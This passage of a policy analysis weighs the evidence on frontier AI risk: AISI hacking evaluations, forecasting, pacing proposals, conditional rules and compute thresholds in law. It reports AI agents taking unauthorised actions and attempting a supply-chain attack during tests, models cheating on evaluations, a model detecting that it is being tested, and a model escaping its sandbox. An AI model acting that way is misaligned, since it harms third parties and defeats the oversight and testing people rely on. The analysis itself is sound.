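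During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). To its credit, AISI published its findings, but the incident shows that testing dangerous models can itself be dangerous.

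Incident records don't reliably show how common a problem is. Victims may not notice an attack, and companies may not want to report one. In a September letter to the AI minister, on UK Parliament's website, Onwurah asked which reporting requirements apply to such incidents and whether they are adequate. It can also be hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. In the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, officials inferred that AI was used from the attack's speed and nature. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase is alarming, but some of it could come from greater awareness.

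Surveys can cover questions that tests can't, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply, but not until 2116 when it was about fully automating every occupation, even though the two questions are close in meaning.

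Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on other questions, have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit forecasting, but reviewers who planned around those probabilities would have been unprepared.

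### Why the test scores are uncertain

Many tests are now too easy for the best models. AISI and METR both have too few tasks that take a person many hours, and new ones are expensive because someone has to design them and time skilled people doing them. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and was useful for one afternoon. Once a model passes nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, and testers know the model is at least that good but can't tell how much better it is.

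AISI found that raising the token cap changes both a model's score and how fast frontier models appear to be improving. If newer models make better use of a large token budget, a low cap will hide some of their progress.

Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that this is becoming the main obstacle to safety testing, because models that detect they are being watched will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not. Detection matters much more when testers want to know whether a model would hack a network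 without permission than when they only want to know whether it can.

Models can also cheat, for example by finding the answer key or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the testers exclude the 20 attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 50/80, or 62.5%.

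A time horizon can magnify the difference between strict and lenient scoring. Assume that a model's odds of success fall by 45% whenever the task length doubles. If strict scoring gives a 50% success rate at some length and lenient scoring gives 70%, the odds under lenient scoring are 70/30, or 2.33. Task length must double about 1.4 times before those odds fall to even, which is a 50% success rate. The lenient time horizon is therefore about 2^1.4, or roughly 2.7, times as long, although the model did the same things. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated cheating, and did not regard them as robust. A reviewer who quotes only one of them is choosing how to score cheating, perhaps without noticing.

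### Dependence on the companies

AISI needs developers' permission to test their closed models. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. When asked about this, the Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, but it didn't say whether Anthropic had withheld the model. Burnham has since asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they can still decline.

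A developer that permits testing can still influence which version the testers see and how long they have, and it may never offer a model that it uses only internally. An institute that wants access to the next model also has a reason to criticise the current one less. There is no sign that AISI has done so. On 28 September, weeks after testing GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Still, the public can't easily tell when a tester has softened a report or not asked for something it expected a company to refuse.

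Testers don't need permission to examine open-weight models. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models at hacking. AISI found that two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. So by testing open-weight models, a government without access to closed ones could learn roughly what the closed frontier could do half a year earlier. At a doubling time of four to five months, capabilities would more than double in that period.

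### Pooling evidence between countries

Few governments have anything like AISI. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary in April, told reporters that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from AISI's work. Countries without their own testers can also use two international panels, which summarise existing research but don't test models.

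The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to support it. DSIT told Parliament that the UK commissioned the first edition and that AISI hosted the secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The United Nations panel has a broader mandate because it must assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

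The Safety Report is probably the better guide to frontier AI, because it concentrates on general-purpose models and its secretariat has had close ties to a working laboratory. Because of those ties, a government that distrusts Britain or the companies working with AISI might prefer the UN panel, which has members from every region. The panel's legitimacy is also limited, because the United States, home to most frontier developers, voted against appointing its members.

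Both panels publish more slowly than new models appear. The 2026 Safety Report came out two months before Mythos Preview, so it could not cover the model that changed British policy that spring. The report stays current for longer on questions that change slowly. The House of Lords Library used it, along with AISI's research, in a briefing for peers on loss of control. According to the briefing, experts agree that current AI systems cannot undermine human control, but disagree about when, if ever, they will be able to. A panel can help legislators a lot by separating settled points from open ones.

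### Whether progress is accelerating

Some of the disagreement about acceleration is over what the word means. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold a year and its chart curves steeply upwards, but the rate of growth is constant. In the stricter sense, growth accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, which raises growth to 5.9-fold a year. After Zero Energy, AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration in hacking ability would slow down.

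Sceptics can accept these measurements and still doubt what people conclude from them. Naam's comparison with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmark gains carry over only partly to ordinary jobs. The OpenAI researcher who fears that testing will fail concedes that models still need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, and that their benchmark scores may partly reflect how poorly tests imitate new situations, but he still expects their power to affect the world to keep growing. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister who wants an international treaty on AI, noted that the debate also includes claims that companies preparing to sell shares are engaging in "marketing hype".

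Hype doesn't explain AISI's cyber results, since AISI has no shares to sell and built the tests itself. Its results are good evidence that models' hacking ability has improved faster in 2026 than before. The evidence for faster progress in general is much weaker, because testers are best at measuring work that a computer can check.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most to Burnham, that AI is starting to speed up AI research in a feedback loop. Such a loop could make each generation of models arrive faster or improve more than the last, but so could more money, more computing power or a good new idea. METR attributed most of the doubling in pace at Anthropic to AI, but it studied one company over one period, and Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. METR would have to repeat the study, preferably at OpenAI and Google DeepMind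 as well, to find out whether the pace doubled once or keeps rising.

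## Whether to act before the evidence is settled

Governments may have to choose a policy long before METR or anyone else can say whether AI is speeding up its own development. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma. General-purpose AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the country exposed to serious harm. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), the experts make no specific policy recommendations, so each government has to decide for itself. Proposals range from relying on existing law while waiting for more evidence to banning the most advanced AI.

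### What a year of waiting costs

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule would cost the economy 10 units a year, and the harm it targets would cost 1,000. There is a 5% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 30% chance that the harm occurs within the year. Officials expect to have proof in twelve months of whether the danger is real, so they are tempted to wait.

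expected loss from waiting = 0.05 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 15

A rule that costs 10 saves 15 if it prevents the harm completely, but only 7.5 if it halves the risk. It has to remove two-thirds of the risk to break even.

The example assumes that officials weigh a small chance of a huge loss at exactly its expected value, that the rule works from its first day, and that they can repeal it as soon as the danger turns out to be imaginary. If they had to keep the rule for five years, then in the 95% of cases where there is no danger, the country would pay 10 a year for four extra years. This would raise the expected cost by 38, to 48, while the rule would save only 15. This is a good argument for sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

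Irreversible harm, by contrast, strengthens the case for acting early. If nobody could ever repair the damage, 1,000 might cover only the first few years of it. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of 100 a year forever has a present value of 100/0.05 = 2,000. The expected loss from waiting then doubles to 30, and even the rule that halves the risk becomes worthwhile. For human extinction, it's doubtful that any finite number is right, so the calculation isn't much help.

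The weakest assumption behind waiting is that proof will arrive. If a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and a real danger would stay hidden for a year 70% of the time, then a year without harm lowers the probability only to about 3.6%. Models also improve during that year, and the absence of harm from weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. That record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

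The 5% is also a guess. With the other numbers unchanged, the fully effective rule is worth adopting at any probability above 3.3%, and the half-effective one above 6.7%, so officials whose guesses differ by a few points can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. In a passage from *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that Casper and colleagues quote, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate it. They are right to warn against treating such figures as measurements, but a government that does nothing is still acting as if the probability is below the break-even point.

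### How much proof to demand

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policy. Newsom made a similar argument that September when he vetoed California's frontier AI bill. Casper and colleagues replied that the evidence about AI is too biased for governments to rely on it this way. Companies disclose what suits them, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for or have taken money from the companies that a rule would bind.

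Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They print three passages with the subject blacked out: a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about California's bill. The passages are hard to tell apart. The comparison is effective rhetoric, but similar wording doesn't make the claims equally wrong. There was already strong evidence in 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody had seen a frontier model cause mass casualties when the 2024 letter was written.

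Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process regulation is more useful to a reviewer. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, documenting risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in February 2025. Britain and the United States each had one, a government AI institute.

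The invented example supports them, but only if the government acts quickly on the evidence. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 and prevents no harm itself, but brings the proof forward from twelve months to six. If the government then imposes the fully effective rule the same day, it avoids about half of the expected loss, or 7.5, for a net gain of a little over 6. Imposing the full rule at the start gains only 5. But if officials need three months after the proof to get the rule into force, the net gain drops to about 2.6, less than they would have gained by acting at once.

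Critics of these measures say they would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if better information persuades legislators to go further, democracy is working as it should. The answer about regulation is convincing, but the answer about burden is weaker for small developers. Reports that nobody in government has the time or skill to read would also burden developers with no benefit.

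They also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. It should have disclosed these ties, but they don't refute the argument.

Bommasani returned to the subject in *Science* in 2025 with a partly different group of co-authors, including the three scholars who led Newsom's expert group. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what Casper and colleagues had asked for. So there is now a good deal of agreement on cheap rules that reveal more about the risks. Neither paper settles what a government should do about an expensive rule when the harm may occur before the risk is proven.

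### Relying on existing law and building resilience

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing legal regime until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other computer systems. He wrote in 2024 that discussion of this risk still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals. Fraud committed with a chatbot is already illegal, and courts can hold companies liable for careless products. A government that relies on these laws avoids writing definitions that it will have to change within a year.

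That case has weakened since he made it. AISI's tests have shown a large increase in hacking ability, and the Hugging Face break-in actually happened. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply to an attack that no human planned. Liability also does too little to deter a company from causing a very large disaster, because the company can't pay damages larger than its assets.

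Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic intervention, but they would not simply wait. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades, because organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They recommend building resilience, which means the ability to limit harm from any source and recover from it. For instance, the same request for a persuasive email could be for marketing or phishing, so email filters and browsers are often a better place for defences than the model. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They warn that restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would create single points of failure.

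Events in 2026 gave them some support. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show how much defenders can gain from a powerful model, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google fit their view that benchmark gains carry over slowly to real work. But Mozilla had a head start on attackers. If Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview to everyone on the same day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws. Resilience also takes time to build, since hospitals and councils can take years to replace old systems. It also offers little protection against a harm from which a society can't recover.

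### Low-regret steps

A low-regret policy is one that a government would be glad to have adopted, or at least not sorry, even if the danger turned out to be small. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, applied this idea to AI that automates AI research. Tim Fist and Saif Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They set five criteria for any intervention:

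- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

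Their recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency, government capacity, risk management, technology for verifying agreements, resilience, competition with China, and diplomacy. The criteria rule out some measures, such as a law forcing companies to publish the science behind their progress. The think tank's researchers would leave that to voluntary disclosure, though they do recommend a law on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They also fear that a political backlash will produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres, and present early preparation partly as a way to avoid that.

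The weakness of the low-regret criteria is that people disagree about what they would regret. Building more government expertise is easy to call low-regret because it is useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls. Extending the American lead over China is much harder to call low-regret. It could give governments more time to manage the risks, as Fist and colleagues hope, or it could convince Chinese leaders that talks about safety are a trick, which would undermine Fist and colleagues' own recommendations on diplomacy. The criteria are a good way for a reviewer to filter policies, but someone still has to decide which futures to test each policy against.

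### Precaution and slowing the frontier

Supporters of precaution put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the strong form of the principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause catastrophic and irreversible harm until they have shown that it is safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes close to this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

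The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution gives no guidance, because holding back has risks too. For AI, those risks could include delayed medicines and an authoritarian state getting ahead. His objection is strong when the possible harms on each side are similar in size. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the risks of going ahead include extinction, because a delayed medicine can still arrive, though too late for some patients.

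Proposals to slow the frontier fall between a ban and low-regret preparation. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development, and Amodei took up the term in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says pacing means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they are, rather than halting training. He proposes first embedding evaluators in each company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit unchecked progress, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

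His first reason is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. The outside evidence for that claim is METR's study of one company. His second reason is the Hugging Face break-in, which caused very little economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

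Amodei also answers a question that the earlier calls for a pause left open, which is what anyone would do with the time. He thinks the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists where the effort would go: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. (Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside it.)

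This is a better argument than a general appeal to slow down, but the comparison with bacteria can work against him. If studying the models of 2023 taught researchers little about those of 2026, studying today's models may teach them little about those of 2029. The value of a slowdown depends on how much safety research carries over from one generation of models to the next, and nobody has measured that well.

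Amodei describes how his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up cures, slowing its development will mean that more patients die before a cure arrives, and a reviewer should count those deaths as a harm of delay.

Rivalry is another obstacle to coordination. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese response called it a "Cold War playbook". Agreement is hard even among American companies. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman walked OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and the newsletter expected the company to find pacing difficult. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would also be legally risky without government support.

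Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the AI race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for it to slow down. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that hold everyone in place. That doesn't mean the rules are bad, but it is a strong reason for a government to set them.

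*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), which attributed the gap to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

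The length of the wait matters a lot when model generations are short. One leading developer's frontier releases in early 2026 were 49 days apart. If all work on the next model stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch each cycle to 63 days and slow the pace by 22%, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 55% to 65%. The real effect would be smaller because staff and older models would keep working. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, and he is probably right about a 14-day wait.

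For a government unsure about acceleration, a waiting period has the advantage that it would hold companies back substantially only if new models sped up AI research a great deal, which is when its supporters want it to apply. If the models contribute little, a company loses little by keeping them out of its research for two months. A binding waiting period would therefore meet the Institute for Progress's cost criterion better than most ways of slowing AI. A voluntary one would fail the criterion about cautious companies, because those companies would wait while their rivals carried on.

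Common Dreams also reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project. They say nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could end up endorsing dangerous development. Fist and colleagues worry instead that governments will regulate badly, and they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They would prepare for it now but use it only if automated research crossed a threshold officials had set in advance.

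### Conditional rules

A conditional rule sets a threshold, which is a stated capability or event, and takes effect only when someone observes it. A complete rule specifies the threshold, the test that detects it, the person who decides whether it has been reached, and the response. AI companies often call these rules "if-then" commitments. According to a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, they are among the practical approaches in the International AI Safety Report, but risk management frameworks are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

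The main advantage of agreeing in advance on a rule that applies only if a danger appears is speed. Legislators can debate the response while the danger is still hypothetical, so officials avoid the three-month delay that did so much harm in the invented example. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can also agree to the same rule, since sceptics expect it never to apply.

The trigger has to come well before the danger. If a government needs *r* months to respond and the measured capability doubles every *d* months, then:

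trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(*r*/*d*)

Suppose officials decide that a time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous, horizons double every four months, and the response takes a year. Horizons would double three times in that year, so the trigger should be 160 ÷ 2³ = 20 hours. METR's older tests were already unreliable at that length, and the choice of how to score cheating can by itself change a measured horizon by a factor of two or more. Officials may therefore still disagree about whether a model has reached the trigger, even when the rule sets a precise number.

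In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open-weight models or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds, and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to the weights.

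Monitoring open models instead of banning them was sensible for the models of 2024, when a premature ban would have hurt researchers and small companies for little gain. But monitoring has to catch a danger before an open release, which cannot be reversed. Closed models can provide early warning. Judging by the lag between closed and open models that AISI found in hacking, a government would have about four to seven months to respond after it sees a dangerous ability in a closed model. That might be enough time for an agency that already has legal powers, but almost certainly not for a legislature starting from nothing.

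Advice to monitor also depends on someone continuing to monitor. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind the agency's study. Casper and colleagues warned the following month that the revocation could permanently stall a proposed rule that would require companies to report on their models and computing power.

Companies have also set conditions for themselves. Anthropic's best-known one, part of its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023, was a promise to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

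There is a reasonable case for changing the condition, since a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But competition was always going to be strongest when the models became dangerous, which is when the condition would have mattered. The company could also rewrite its own condition. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a voluntary condition that would be very expensive to honour, even if the company meant it sincerely.

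Voluntary restraint still has some value. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident forced it to. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. However, these pauses lasted weeks, and the companies chose when to end them.

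Amodei also writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but he states no specific trigger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice in time and then stop.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI now wants a shared requirement for developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A law could remove much of that disadvantage among companies under the same government. Legislators can also weaken a condition,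 but they have to vote on the change in public.

It is unclear whether the companies would accept such a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's second essay, but says Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, which would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

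## Which developers and models a rule should cover

The bill Bullock wants someone to write would have to say whom it binds. So would any licence, standard or audit requirement, since no government wants to inspect every student who trains a small model. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, Bullock and his co-authors noted that industry and government mostly agree on treating the most advanced AI as a separate category. The harder part is deciding where the category begins. Legislators have four main ways to draw the line:

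- **Training compute:** the rule covers models that took more than a set amount of computation to train.
- **Company size:** the rule covers developers above a set revenue or research budget.
- **Measured capability:** the rule covers models that reach a set score on a test of something dangerous, such as hacking.
- **Official designation:** an official names the models that the rule covers.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes a useful checklist for comparing the four criteria. Officials who review the law's definitions must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Compute does fairly well on all three, and company size does fairly well on the first two. Measured capability does badly because nobody can run the test until the model exists,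 but it is the only one of the four that measures the danger directly.

### Estimating training compute

Developers can use the six-times rule to estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before they start:

C = 6ND

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, popularised the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To predict each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

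Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta trained its model with nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or 38% of California's threshold of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens.

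For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters, because the rest add no computation. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Counting every parameter would wrongly put the model well above the threshold, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

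### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute | Company test | Modified models | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | A company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, for most duties | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes count towards the total | January 2026 |
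| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | January 2027 |

A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer can rebut that presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using published criteria that include the model's test results and number of users. The one-third rule comes from non-binding guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025.

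In the three US states, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates (companies under common control). A developer above the compute line but below the revenue line has some duties, but most of California's requirements apply only to developers above both, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts universities doing academic research and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definitions almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

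California legislators narrowed their bill to address opposition, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York narrowed its law too. As first signed, the act had a separate rule covering models made by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's summary. In distillation, a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Amendments in March 2026 removed the distillation rule, as Maldonado recounts in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

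The American rule doesn't make clear whether a company that modifies a model must count the original training towards its own total training compute. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If the original training counts, Airbnb might technically qualify as a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of them for customer service. If it doesn't, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could adapt near-frontier open-weight models with little oversight.

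Suppose the original model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a hotel chain uses another 10²² to adapt it. If the original compute counts, the chain crosses California's threshold after contributing less than 0.01% of the compute. Under the EU's guidelines, the chain would become responsible for the model only after adding a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's approach is clearer and fairer to ordinary businesses, but a company could probably add a dangerous skill with much less compute than that.

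### How many models cross each line

Only a few models exceed California's threshold today. The first was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, according to Maldonado. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted a handful after Illinois passed its law. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 models above California's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's threshold is lower and covers many more models, and Epoch had identified over 30 above it by mid-2025.

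In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's training-compute threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed California's. They estimate that a moving threshold, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

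California's law will spread to new companies more slowly than the number of models grows, because one company can train a dozen models and the revenue test exempts smaller developers from most duties. The EU has no revenue test, so the number of companies its rules cover is likely to grow faster.

### Why compute is a weak proxy

Compute appealed to legislators, Caputo (2025) explains, because regulators could see which companies were buying the resources for large training runs and roughly predict what the resulting models could do. The rules would also fall on large companies that could afford to comply. But Caputo saw increasing evidence that developers were moving away from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that this shift would undermine rules built around that stage.

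One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was meant to cover, while covering more models as developers' budgets grew.

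Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, can also add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding in January 2025, although V3 had needed only a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. California counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but a model with a small total still falls below the state's threshold.

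Models such as o1 also improve when they have more time to work on an answer, but none of the four laws counts the computation a model does while in use. In AISI's network attack test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 got much further when testers raised its token limit.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, can give the small model much of the larger one's ability. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens of such output takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of California's threshold. New York's original rule might have covered such a model, depending on its cost, but the current rule wouldn't unless officials also counted the larger model's compute.

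The US state laws cover only models that developers trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a specialised model built purely to design proteins or viruses would fall outside them however much compute its training used. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the state laws have no similar threshold.

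Even counting the operations is difficult, because the total depends on which work is included. A developer might spend 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the final version of a model, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on training branches it abandons, and 10²⁵ on generating synthetic training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over California's threshold, but the final version alone is well under it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting abandoned branches and repeated work, because otherwise developers could leave out large parts of the process. California's law doesn't mention abandoned branches or repeated work.

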